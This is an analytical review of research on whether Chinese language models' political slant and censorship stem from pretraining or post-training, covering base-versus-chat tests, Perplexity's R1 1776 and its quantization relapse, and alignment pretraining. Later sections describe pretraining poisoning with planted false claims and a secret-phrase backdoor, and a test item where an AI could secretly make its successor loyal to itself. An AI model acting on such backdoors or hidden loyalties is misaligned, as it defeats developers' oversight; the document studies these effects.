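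Reasoning had the opposite effect on GLM, lowering its score from −0.10 to −2.47, well below the base model's score without reasoning. GLM's apparent shift towards China may therefore be limited to how it begins an answer. The shift is still a result of post-training, but it is a poor example of a company making its model loyal to a country.

### The language gap in base models

The same data can help date the gap between answers in Chinese and in English, which Waight and colleagues attribute to training text. All seven base models were more favourable to China when the scenario was in Chinese. The differences ranged from 0.06 to 0.81 log-odds, with an average of 0.32. If the language made no difference, all seven would move in the same direction with a probability of only

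2 × (1/2)⁷ ≈ 0.016

The average gap among the chat versions was 0.52, but individual results ranged from −0.99 for Qwen to +2.64 for Mistral. Bladon and Bent compared each chat version's gap with that of its base model and found no significant difference (p = 0.66). They treat this as a failure to show that Chinese prompts amplify the effects of post-training. The result also suggests that a small language gap exists before post-training, as one would expect if models learn different associations from Chinese and English text.

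The results warrant caution because the researchers had Claude translate the scenarios into Chinese in the style of Xinhua, the state news agency. A base model continues text in whatever style it receives, so prompts that read like official news could draw out official associations that everyday Chinese would not.

The most striking language effect in the chat versions was in Mistral, which disfavoured France in English and favoured it in French. But the two scores may not measure the same thing, because Mistral's combined probability for the two permitted answers was 0.09 in English and 0.60 in French.

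### Why a neutral base model may still have absorbed a slant

Waight and colleagues found that training Llama 2 on additional Chinese text, especially scripted news, made its answers more favourable to China's government. Qwen's developers must also have used a lot of text written under censorship, yet the base model's answers favoured neither side. The two results are compatible, partly because the studies' questions covered different subjects.

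Bladon and Bent needed scenarios in which any country could play either role. This ruled out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Hong Kong and the origins of COVID-19, the subjects on which they expect Chinese models to have the strongest preferences. A model could learn from official media's detailed accounts of those subjects, but an invented incident in which Indonesia shoots down a Chinese aircraft would require it to extend a general attitude to a new case.

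The result also seems to depend on Qwen having been pretrained mainly on Chinese text, which may not be true. Bladon and Bent describe the base model that way, but *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the previous generation's corpus as covering about 30 languages, along with large amounts of code and mathematics. If Qwen 2.5's corpus was similar, foreign accounts of China could have offset the official ones. A neutral score for such a model would be weak evidence about a model trained only on the censored Chinese web.

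The format of the test could also hide a slant. A base model that receives a multiple-choice question may continue it as one item in a quiz, where the correct letter is A about as often as B. Suppose the model treats the letter as arbitrary 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise chooses China with a probability of 0.95. Its overall probability of choosing China is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.545

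which gives log-odds of only +0.18. If post-training teaches the model to answer every question on its content, the probability rises to 0.95 and the log-odds to +2.94. The slant is the same size before and after, but the measured change is almost as large as Qwen's.

The numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that Qwen's base model behaves this way. Bladon and Bent reply that their test can detect a preference in Qwen, since it detected one in the chat version. That result is good evidence that the test works on a model trained to answer questions, but weaker evidence that it works on a base model. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out hidden slants in base models, and that they cannot tell whether post-training creates a preference or makes an existing one measurable.

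As a simple control, the researchers could give the base model an unpolitical dispute in the same format, such as one between a burglar and a homeowner. If the model confidently chose the homeowner, that would show the format can reveal its judgements, and its neutrality between countries would be much stronger evidence that it favours neither.

Even if post-training created Qwen's preference, Alibaba may not have intended it. Bladon and Bent point out that training a model to be helpful or cautious might change its attitude to countries as a side effect. The companies disclose too little for outsiders to determine which part of post-training was responsible.

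### False statements that a base model rates as more probable

A test of facts on the excluded subjects gave a less neutral result. Sanchez (2026), in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, tested Qwen3-8B-Base on 31 facts about subjects such as Tibet, Hong Kong and religious freedom. For each fact, the model received a short heading and assigned a probability to one true statement and several false ones written to resemble official accounts. The margin is

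log P(true statement) − log P(most probable false statement)

so a positive number means the model rated the true statement as more probable than every alternative. This happened for 14 of the 31 facts. Sanchez also sorted the facts by how confrontational they were.

| Type of fact | True statement most probable | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 8 of 9 | +3.95 |
| Pointed | 2 of 9 | −4.42 |
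| Accusatory | 3 of 8 | −2.30 |
| Provocative | 1 of 5 | −6.18 |

Sanchez interprets the decline as suppression, arguing that as the framing becomes more hostile, alignment (post-training meant to make a model behave as its developer wants) keeps the model from outputting facts it has learned. But Qwen3-8B-Base has not had that training, so any suppression must come from the pretraining text or from instruction data that Alibaba mixed into it.

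It is also doubtful that the test shows suppression, because the four levels mostly concern different facts, not the same fact in stronger language. The neutral statement about Tiananmen, that the government deployed military forces against civilian protesters in 1989, has a margin of +17.96. The provocative one, that discussion of the massacre is censored in mainland China, has a margin of −17.56. A model could easily have learned the first fact better than the second.

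Chance explains much of the rest. The examples that Sanchez prints in full have three false alternatives, so a model with no preference would rate the true statement highest about a quarter of the time. That would be five or six of the 22 non-neutral facts, and the model got six. Such a model would also have a negative average margin, because the test compares the true statement with the highest-scoring false one. A model that had firmly absorbed the official account should have done worse than chance.

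Length and unusual wording both lower a statement's log-probability, and Sanchez does not correct for length. One true statement says that religions must undergo "sinicization", a rare word. One of the false statements about Tiananmen ends with the common phrase "as part of the standard curriculum". These differences in wording could move a margin by several points, regardless of what the model had learned about Chinese politics.

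Sanchez tested only the Qwen3 family, so it isn't clear whether the pattern has anything to do with China. Testing the same 31 facts on a base model from another country, such as Llama's, would be an easy check. If Llama's model failed on the same facts, the wording would be the likely cause. If it passed most of them, that would be better evidence that Qwen's pretraining left it with gaps or a slant.

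### Which prompts post-training treats differently

Researchers can also compare the two versions' internal activations. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* introduces a method in which researchers fine-tune a base model on ordinary user requests until its activations closely match those of the chat version. They then give both models new prompts. If the activations still differ on some of these prompts, post-training has probably changed something that the ordinary requests did not reveal.

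The new prompts came in 518 groups of ten, on a wide range of subjects. For Qwen2.5, the group on politically sensitive Chinese topics differed more than any other, by about four standard deviations. The result for an early DeepSeek model was weaker, and on one of the two measures of difference it was unremarkable.

One of the study's headings refers to censorship in base models, but in the detailed results the model examined is the chat version, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the base model is the comparison. The result is therefore evidence of a change during post-training. Llama 2 showed no such change, so post-training in general doesn't seem to cause it.

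The researchers contradict themselves about whether the behaviour was deliberately trained. They describe it as deliberate in their detailed results, but in discussing limitations they rightly say that this kind of comparison cannot show intent. General safety training might instead have affected answers on controversial subjects more in Qwen than in Llama.

This method cannot reveal a slant that the two versions share. If Qwen's base model had already learned the official account of Tiananmen and post-training had not changed it, the two versions' activations would differ little. The study supports an effect of post-training but provides no evidence against an effect of pretraining.

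### What a "base" model has already read

A model counts as a base model if it has had no post-training, whatever its pretraining text contained. It may therefore have had some training in how to answer users, although all these comparisons are based on the assumption that it has had none. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating base models, notes that developers sometimes split pretraining into two stages and use a smaller, more specialised set of text in the second, which is known as mid-training.

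Yang and colleagues write that Alibaba's Qwen2, like earlier Qwen models, was pretrained partly on high-quality instruction data covering many tasks, to improve its ability to follow instructions. They also used Qwen models to filter the pretraining corpus and to write some of it. If any of those models had learned to avoid political subjects, the next base model could have learned the same avoidance from its pretraining text, though Yang and colleagues do not say whether this happened.

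In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics problems and checked whether each model answered the problem or just continued the text. The Qwen2.5 base models answered every time, even without the formatting that marks a user's question and the reply. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often without that formatting, so the researchers regard it as nearly a pure base model. They suspect that Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on questions joined to their answers. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) also describes the Qwen2.5 base models as strong at following instructions.

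Some researchers go further and convert the whole corpus. *FineInstructions* (2026) turns web documents into pairs of instructions and answers, then pretrains models with 1.8 billion weights on those pairs. Such a model would be a base model by the usual definition, although its training text is all of a kind that other developers save for post-training.

Ordinary web pages can have a similar effect, because people post their conversations with chatbots online. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that base models refused 48 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 90 per cent for chat models. Copied chatbot text probably doesn't explain all of the base models' refusals, since a comment under the post reports that Pythia, whose training data predates ChatGPT, refused 13 per cent.

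Contamination would make a base model more like its chat version, so it cannot easily explain why Bladon and Bent found such a large difference between the two versions of Qwen. If anything, the full effect of Alibaba's instruction data may be larger than they measured. Contamination is a serious problem for Sanchez's result, however, because a Qwen base model that rates an official falsehood above the truth could have learned to do so from state media, instruction data or text written by an earlier chat model, and the test does not show which.

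### Models with published training data

Researchers can know what a base model was trained on, rather than guess, if its developer publishes the text. Ceron and colleagues used OLMo 3, an open American model. They had the text used in its pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and a copy of the model after each stage.

They took samples of documents from each stage and had a language model judge whether each one supported or opposed eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or tighter limits on migration. The stance of a corpus on a policy is

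(supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

so 75 supporting documents and 25 opposing ones give +0.5. The researchers then compared the eight scores with the stances the model expressed when they asked it about the 239 policy statements described earlier.

OLMo's base model already leaned in the same direction as the later versions on these policies, only less strongly. Its stances correlated with those in its pretraining text at about 0.91 (95 per cent interval 0.59 to 0.98). After supervised fine-tuning, the model's stances correlated with those in the fine-tuning text at 0.96. With only eight policies, this small rise is weak evidence of a real difference.

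OLMo's developers saved the base model before fine-tuning it, so the fine-tuning data cannot have caused the base model's stances, though it could have strengthened them. Political documents were rarer in the post-training data than in the pretraining corpora (about 2.5 per cent on average, against 5.4), but they were more one-sided. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in OLMo's main pretraining corpus and by 6.3 to 1 in its fine-tuning data.

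The correlations are less informative than they look because the study's four pretraining corpora, from three developers, correlated with one another at 0.96 on average. OLMo's stances would therefore probably match another developer's corpus almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say their results do not establish causation, and that changing the text might not change the model by a corresponding amount.

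Researchers also can't use OLMo to study what a Chinese developer adds in post-training, because OLMo's developer doesn't have to follow Chinese censorship rules. But they can use it to trace how censorship affects the early stages of training. They could search the published corpus for documents about the Tiananmen crackdown, check whether any came from a chatbot, and test what each saved version of the model had learned. Bladon and Bent suggest using copies saved at different stages of training, like OLMo's, as the next step in their own work.

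### Changing one stage at a time

A controlled experiment can vary the earlier text while keeping the later training the same. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes such an experiment on Qwen3-14B Base. One copy of the model is trained on about 40,000 artificial documents intended to change its attitude to animal welfare, mixed with about 17,500 ordinary educational web pages. The control copy is trained on the same total amount of text, all of it educational pages. Both copies then receive the same instruction training, which uses about eight times as many tokens as the mixture. Any consistent difference between the finished models must come from the artificial documents.

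Waight and colleagues ran an experiment with the same structure on Llama 2, using scripted news as the planted text. This design uses more training after the planted text, which would make the test more realistic for commercial models. But a Qwen base model may already have been trained on instruction data, so an open model such as OLMo would be a cleaner starting point.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) swapped the fine-tuning data between two models to measure the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning at once. They studied cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. In one test, a model chooses a level of funding, but one version of the question first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74 per cent. The bias score reflects how far that number moves the answer.

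The two models were OLMo-7B, an earlier member of the OLMo family, and Google's T5-11B. Each came with its own instruction data, Tulu 2 for OLMo and Flan for T5. The researchers trained both base models on both datasets, using three random seeds for each combination because chance slightly changes the results of training. They then measured 32 biases in each model and treated the scores as coordinates, so that models with similar biases lie close together.

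Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. Sharing a base reduced the average distance between models by about 11 per cent, from 1.33 to 1.18, while sharing the instruction data reduced it by only about 4 per cent, from 1.28 to 1.24. The researchers found the same ordering in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned on two shared datasets.

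Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining and that fine-tuning makes only minor adjustments. Their evidence supports ranking pretraining above fine-tuning in these experiments, but the groups still overlap a good deal. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as training text, so some of the effect they attribute to pretraining may come from the architecture. The researchers also trained only LoRA corrections to the weights and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Both choices could have made fine-tuning look less important, although the Llama 2 and Mistral versions did not use LoRA.

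The larger difficulty in applying this to censorship is that neither dataset was designed to change the biases being measured, whereas a Chinese developer who trains a model on official answers about Taiwan is trying to change what it says about Taiwan. Fine-tuning may be very effective on the subjects it targets even if it leaves other biases mostly unchanged.

The swap would still be a good test of political answers. Researchers could train one Chinese and one Western base model on a Chinese company's post-training data, then train fresh copies of both on a Western company's data. If both models favoured China after the Chinese data and neither did after the Western data, post-training would be enough to explain a shift like Qwen's. If the Chinese base model favoured China whichever data it was trained on, the preference would probably have been in the base model already, in a form the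 forced choice could not detect.

Companies rarely publish their post-training data, but a possible substitute is to train a different base model on a Chinese chat model's answers. Casademunt and colleagues tested a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, but its lower rate of false answers is hard to interpret. Llama's pretraining may have kept it from adopting R1's false answers, or the training set may have contained few answers about banned subjects, in which case Llama had little censorship to learn.

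## Whether later fine-tuning can undo what pretraining taught

DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, so any company could train it further. Perplexity, an American AI search company, did so in February 2025 and called the result R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. According to the model's page, *R1 1776*, the purpose was to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship.

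How far fine-tuning can undo the effects of censored pretraining text should depend on whether the model learned the facts but does not output them, absorbed a slant, or never learned the facts.

### Bringing out facts that a model withholds

*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Perplexity trained R1 to answer questions factually on topics censored in China. Human experts listed about 300 such topics. Perplexity built a classifier to recognise text on them in several languages and used it to select 40,000 prompts, an average of about 130 per topic. The company then produced a factual answer to each prompt, with reasoning in R1's usual style, and fine-tuned R1 on the pairs.

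Perplexity tested the new model on 1,000 prompts about frequently censored topics. Human and language-model judges rated none of its answers as censored, compared with about 85 per cent of the original R1's, about 5 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and none of GPT-4o's. The training did little damage to performance on other tests. The largest reported drop was on a set of competition mathematics problems, from 80.96 to 79.8 per cent.

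A result like this is plausible if R1 had already learned the facts, and it probably had learned most of them. In Casademunt and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-R1 stated around 90% of the facts under some conditions. If so, the 130 examples per topic only had to change whether the model used what it had learned.

But the perfect score comes from Perplexity's own test of a model it trained. The judges looked for evasion and for what Perplexity calls "overly sanitized responses", so a frank answer with the wrong dates could have passed. Casademunt and colleagues scored answers against lists of facts and found no method that eliminated false answers from the Chinese models they studied. Unlike Perplexity, they didn't train a model on the censored subjects, so the two results don't contradict each other.

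Two of the methods that worked best for Casademunt and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged. One omitted the chat formatting and had the model continue a piece of text. The other put 16 of the model's own truthful answers, on unrelated subjects, before the question. If changing the prompt can bring out a fact, the fact must already be in the weights, so fine-tuning to bring it out does not undo anything pretraining taught.

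### How rounding the weights brought refusals back

Even trained refusals may be harder to remove than Perplexity's test suggested. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for topics a model will not discuss. The program begins the model's reasoning with a phrase such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes" and lets the model continue the list. It then has the model write and answer six requests about each topic, and counts the topic as forbidden if the model refuses at least half the time.

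They ran the program on a version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. The original model refused none of ten groups of topics sensitive in China, including human rights, COVID-19 and the status of Taiwan and Tibet. After quantization, which rounds each weight from 16 bits to 8 to save memory, the same model refused all ten. When asked to explain the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989, the original model described the protests, while the quantized one replied with an apology.

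A Perplexity engineer confirmed to Rager and colleagues that the company's own service had also been running the rounded version, although Perplexity had evaluated the unrounded one during development. The company had fixed this by 8 April 2025.

The forum post *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing* offers a guess at the cause, which is that fine-tuning changed the weights by less than the size of a rounding step. Suppose the rounded weights can take only the values 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and so on. If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.512 to 0.514, then

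before fine-tuning: 0.512 → 0.51

after fine-tuning: 0.514 → 0.51

and the change disappears.

That can't be the whole explanation. A weight that moves from 0.514 to 0.516 has its rounded value jump from 0.51 to 0.52. With changes of 0.002 and steps of 0.01, about one weight in five would make such a jump, and the average change over many weights would still be 0.002. Rounding would then make the fine-tuning noisier without cancelling it. This better fits another suggestion in the same post, that whatever the model had learned in order to stop refusing was too fragile to survive numerical error. Nobody involved seems to have checked by measuring the changes in the weights.

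The result is a reason for caution about fine-tuning in general, but it is not evidence about pretraining. The 70-billion-weight model descends from Meta's Llama 3.3, so its refusals on Chinese politics almost certainly came from DeepSeek's fine-tuning. Perplexity's own fine-tuning then suppressed the refusals, but rounding the model's weights brought them back. If one round of fine-tuning can leave an earlier one largely intact, there is even less reason to expect fine-tuning to erase what a model learned from hundreds of billions of tokens.

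### A correction that works better in English

R1 1776 did worse in Chinese than in English when outsiders tested it. China Media Project questioned the free version on Perplexity's service for *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (4 March 2025). In English, the model treated most contentious subjects with more nuance than the original, but its answers in Chinese had hardly changed. It still replied that Taiwan "has been an inalienable part of China since ancient times", and it praised the government's human rights record in Xinjiang.

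A developer who goes by xlr8harder gave several models 50 requests for text critical of the Chinese government. BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* reports that R1 1776 refused many of the requests in Chinese.

China Media Project ran its test before Perplexity fixed the rounding problem, so its researchers may have been questioning the rounded model, and xlr8harder may have been too. Lin recommends judging fine-tuning by comparing a model with and without it while keeping any external filters the same, which testers cannot guarantee when they use an online service. Still, rounding alone would not explain why the answers were better in English, because Rager and colleagues found that it restored refusals in both languages.

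Xlr8harder suspects that training a model to be frank generalises less well to Chinese because so much of the Chinese political text it learned from is censored. Vagrant Gautam, a computational linguist quoted by BusinessGhana, gives a simpler explanation, that a model trained on little Chinese-language criticism of the government is less likely to produce any. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also complied with requests less often in Chinese, and its American developer had no legal duty to censor it, so deliberate censorship can't be the only cause of such gaps. But Claude translated the requests, and xlr8harder could not check the translations. The BusinessGhana article also quotes Chris Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute, who points out that safety training works unevenly across languages.

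The Taiwan answer is more informative than the refusals. Training a model not to refuse does not determine what it writes instead. If most of the Chinese sentences about Taiwan in its pretraining text repeat the official phrase, the model may be most likely to write that phrase once it stops refusing. DeepSeek could also have taught the phrase directly in post-training.

Waight and colleagues' Llama 2 experiment also suggests that the language of a correction matters, since the slant in Chinese weakened when they translated the post-training examples into Chinese. Perplexity's experience would be easier to interpret if someone fine-tuned two copies of R1 on the same factual answers, one in English and the other in Chinese, and questioned both copies in both languages without rounding the weights.

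### Preferences planted in the pretraining text

Nobody outside DeepSeek can retrain R1 without the censored text in its pretraining data. Better evidence about slant absorbed in pretraining comes from smaller models whose training text researchers controlled. These experiments use stand-ins for censorship, some of which resemble it more closely than others.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens. They planted dialogues, making up 0.1 per cent of the tokens, that took a side in 100 comparisons. Half the comparisons were between rival products, such as HP and Epson printers, and the researchers picked the favoured product at random. The rest were factual, and the dialogues always gave a wrong answer, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest.

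All the models then went through supervised fine-tuning and preference training on standard data meant to make them helpful and safe. The researchers had held back ten questions for each comparison, and used them to measure whether the model gave a higher probability to a reply on the planted side or to one on the other side.

Models trained on the planted dialogues still favoured the planted side more often than models trained without them, for both products and facts. The researchers show the sizes of these shifts only in charts. In one example they print, a model with 7 billion weights was asked whether Texas is larger than California. It replied that Texas is slightly smaller and supported this with a false area for each state.

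An important similarity between the planted text and state-coordinated media is repetition. The researchers wrote 40 training questions for each comparison, or 4,000 short dialogues in all. These had to fill 100 million tokens, so each dialogue must have appeared many times, probably hundreds. The false claims also had to compete with ordinary web pages that gave the right answer, as official claims about China do in a corpus that includes foreign text.

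In other respects, the planted text was more likely to survive post-training than real censored text would be. The dialogues were laid out as chats between a user and an assistant, so they resembled the researchers' later questions more closely than a newspaper article would. The post-training examples were also general, so few, if any, could have contradicted the planted claims. Zhang and colleagues also planted a behaviour that post-training did address, a tendency to comply with harmful requests after a secret phrase, and safety training removed it as far as they could measure. They caution that their models may have been too weak to learn that behaviour properly. Even so, the contrast suggests that the planted beliefs survived largely because little or nothing in post-training contradicted them.

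### Different pretraining followed by the same post-training

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on attitudes instead of isolated claims. They tested whether a model learns how an AI behaves from the descriptions of AI in its pretraining text, which include a lot of science fiction about machines that turn on people.

Their test has 4,174 questions, each of which puts an AI in a difficult situation and offers two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to the AI's own. The researchers call the second choice misaligned, meaning it goes against what the developers intended.

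The experiment compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One learned from ordinary web text. A second learned from text filtered with a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, which made up over 9 per cent of the main corpus. The remaining two learned from ordinary text plus about 1 per cent artificial documents, which other language models wrote in forms such as news articles, research papers and stories. One model's added documents showed AIs choosing the misaligned action, and the other's showed them choosing the aligned action.

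The researchers wrote the documents to match 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. They wrote none for the other 1,503. The table gives the percentage of the base models' choices that were misaligned.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most of it removed | 31 | 22 |
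| Misbehaving AIs added | 51 | 40 |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9 | 6 |

All four models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of two passes through 2.15 million example conversations, followed by preference training on 270,000 pairs of answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text made the misaligned choice 34 per cent of the time, and the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs did so 9 per cent of the time. The gap between them had shrunk from 36 percentage points to 25, so more than two thirds of it remained. This comparison is approximate because the tests before and after post-training used different instructions.

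This is good evidence that one-sided text in pretraining can still affect a model after substantial post-training. However, the model pretrained with added documents about misbehaving AIs started out more misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text, but ended up less misaligned after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour early in training may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. If that is right, a slant might sometimes be easier to correct in a model trained on a lot of propaganda, provided that the later training addresses it.

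Most of the post-training did not address deception and the pursuit of power, which were the subjects of the test questions. Its safety examples covered misuse and toxic language. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and say that more targeted post-training might have a different effect. They trained each model only once, because each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

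The experiment resembles censorship more in structure than in subject. The added documents were a small share of the corpus, all on one side, in many formats and on one range of subjects, much like official text about the Party. But a model has no independent evidence about how it ought to behave as an AI, so the descriptions it reads may influence it unusually strongly, whereas a claim about Tiananmen has to fit with everything else it has learned about 1989. The artificial documents also covered each question far more thoroughly than the state is likely to cover any particular political question.

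### Drifting back towards pretraining

The effects of fine-tuning may also fade if developers later train the model on something else. Ji and colleagues, cited by Tice and colleagues, found that fine-tuned models resist further training and revert towards tendencies they learned in pretraining. They call this elasticity, and their evidence suggests that it grows with model size and the amount of pretraining text.

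One argument for expecting something of the kind treats a model as a program for compressing text. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so training a model on a text amounts to finding a shorter code for it. Tice and colleagues' models learned from 550 billion tokens in pretraining and about 4 billion in supervised fine-tuning. If a change in the weights made the code for every token one bit longer, the cost would be

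pretraining text: 550 billion bits

fine-tuning text: 4 billion bits

A model that had to compress both with limited capacity would therefore sacrifice the fine-tuning text first.

Developers usually fine-tune a model without showing it the pretraining text again, which weakens this argument. Nothing then penalises the model for predicting that text badly, and models do forget things this way. The argument is stronger if the later training includes text like the original corpus. A company that corrected a Chinese model's political answers and then trained it on a new crawl of the Chinese web might well lose part of the correction.

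### Associations outside the corrected topics

A developer who wants to correct a model has to choose examples, and the model may learn no more than the examples require. Suppose a model has absorbed an association that lowers its log-odds of describing any protest favourably by 1. Fine-tuning on direct questions about protests could remove the association. It could also leave the association alone and teach the model to add 1 whenever someone asks for its opinion:

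direct question: −1 + 1 = 0

labelling a headline: −1 + 0 = −1

Both solutions give the same answers to every training question, so the training data cannot determine which one the model learns. They differ only on tasks missing from that data, such as sorting news or summarising a petition. Yang and Roberts' headline classifiers kept the slant of their embeddings in this way after training on general news.

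R1 1776 could have this problem because Perplexity's classifier selected prompts that were clearly about sensitive topics, and the evaluation covered sensitive topics too. A model could answer all of them frankly and still label headlines about Hong Kong more negatively. An easy check would be to have R1 and R1 1776 label a set of headlines, with no mention of politics in the instructions.

Sanchez tested most directly whether correcting some political facts also corrects others. The method leaves Qwen3 unchanged and adds a small adapter with 786,432 trainable parameters between the model's last layer and its output. Sanchez trained the adapter on 15 of the 31 facts described earlier, until the true statement was more probable than every false one by a set margin, and then tested it on the other 16.

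The adapter learned all 15 training facts. On the other 16, the average success rate ranged from 11 to 39 per cent, depending on model size and adapter type. A model with no preference would succeed about 25 per cent of the time, so this is little or no evidence that the correction spread.

It is unclear whether the adapter helped. Sanchez reports that Qwen3-8B-Base got 14 of the 31 facts (45 per cent) right without it, but elsewhere gives a success rate without it of 6.5 per cent on the held-out facts. The held-out facts were chosen at random from the same 31, so the two figures should be close, and Sanchez doesn't explain the difference. If 45 per cent is right, correcting 15 facts made the model worse on the rest.

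Other results are more encouraging. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, documents about well-behaved AIs reduced misaligned choices from 40 to 6 per cent on questions the documents did not cover, almost as large an effect as on the questions they did cover. Casademunt and colleagues trained models on general examples of honesty, and the models' answers on Chinese politics improved. In both cases, the examples shared a principle that the model could apply elsewhere. A list of corrected facts about Tibet and Falun Gong may not have such a principle unless it also explains why the official accounts are wrong.

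The same documents about AI hardly changed the models' scores on a standard personality questionnaire, though they did lower scores on some undesirable traits such as manipulativeness. Tice and colleagues conclude that the documents' effect on personality in general may be fairly narrow.

### Facts that were never in the text

Fine-tuning can supply a fact that is missing from pretraining. Slocum, Minder and colleagues used artificial documents to teach models invented facts, which the models then applied in related tasks. A model should be able to learn a true fact in the same way, but it may need many documents. Kandpal and colleagues found that recall kept improving until a model had seen thousands of relevant documents. Those documents were scattered through an enormous corpus, however, and the same number would probably have more effect in a concentrated course of fine-tuning.

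R1 1776's roughly 130 examples per topic may therefore have been enough to get R1 to state facts it had learned from foreign text, but they would teach little to a model that had never encountered the subject. A topic such as the Cultural Revolution involves hundreds of people and events, and the model's answer about any that the examples did not mention would depend on pretraining.

Fine-tuning may also teach a model to give confident details whether or not it knows any, if the training answers contain names and dates for which the model has no other support. Its answers on other obscure subjects could then become less accurate, but a test that counts evasions would record this as an improvement. To detect the problem, researchers would have to check the details, as Casademunt and colleagues did, and include subjects that the fine-tuning left out.

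Filtering experiments come closest to imitating omission, because researchers choose which subject to delete and know what is missing. Tice and colleagues cite work by O'Brien and colleagues in which rigorous filtering left models deeply ignorant of a technical topic. O'Brien and colleagues, who wanted to keep dangerous knowledge out of models that anyone can download, describe the resulting gap as resistant to tampering. The same resistance would hinder anyone trying to restore knowledge of a censored subject. But technical expertise depends on many connected facts, so a single political fact, such as the date of a massacre, should be much easier to restore.

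Tice and colleagues' filtered model gives a hint of what omission does to attitudes. When told that it was an AI, it answered the personality questionnaire closer to random than the other models did. They take this to mean that it had a poor idea of how an AI should behave. It had not learned the opposite of the deleted text. The gap did not prevent learning either, since adding documents about well-behaved AIs to filtered text worked about as well as adding them to ordinary text. By analogy, a model with nothing in its corpus about a banned movement might be quite easy to inform, because it has no official account to displace. The analogy is loose, since the researchers added those documents during pretraining and not after it.

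### Adding raw text instead of answers

A developer can also continue pretraining on fuller text, then repeat the post-training. In principle, this works better than fine-tuning on answers for both missing facts and absorbed slant, because the model encounters a subject in many contexts, as it would have in an uncensored corpus, rather than learning only how to respond when a user raises it.

Tice and colleagues found that adding documents about well-behaved AIs after pretraining worked almost as well as including them throughout. They trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half from such documents and half repeated from its earlier training. After post-training, this model made the misaligned choice 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for a model trained on about ten times as many such documents throughout pretraining.

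It was also cheap. If a full run of 550 billion tokens takes 20,000 hours on one chip, a billion tokens should take roughly

20,000 × 1 / 550 ≈ 36 hours

not counting the post-training. A university could afford that for a model of this size.

The training somewhat reduced general ability, with average scores on seven standard tests falling from 49 to 47 per cent. Tice and colleagues describe factual recall as largely unaffected, but the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 53 to 47 per cent. That drop is not negligible for a method one might use to restore facts. They suggest that part of the decline on such tests occurred because the original corpus had been tuned to improve scores on some of them.

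The choice of text mattered more than the amount. A related test used about 880 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast artificial companion. These stories helped much less than documents about AIs in the situations that the questions described. This suggests that, for a model trained on censored text, a large amount of general writing from Taiwan or Hong Kong might help less than a smaller collection directly about the censored events.

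Waight and colleagues made Llama 2's answers more favourable to the Chinese government by training it on a few million tokens of scripted news. A similar amount of independent reporting in Chinese might make a Chinese model's answers less favourable, but they did not test this. The reporting would have to be chosen carefully, because even the ordinary Chinese web text they used made Llama 2's answers more favourable.

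Text has more influence when it comes late in training, whoever supplies it. In Tice and colleagues' base models, documents about misbehaving AIs also had a larger effect near the end of training, and some of the models trained on them late stayed more misaligned after post-training. If the next developer trained a model on a corpus full of official news, that could likewise undo a correction made by continued pretraining.

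For a Chinese model, the developer would also have to start from the base version and replace the original post-training, or the old refusals could hide what the model had newly learned. Someone would also have to find or write the documents. Well-known events such as the 1989 crackdown have a large independent literature in Chinese, but if censors erased posts about a local protest within hours, only a few may survive. A developer could have language models write documents about censored history, as Tice and colleagues did for their own documents, but the models would need reliable accounts to work from.
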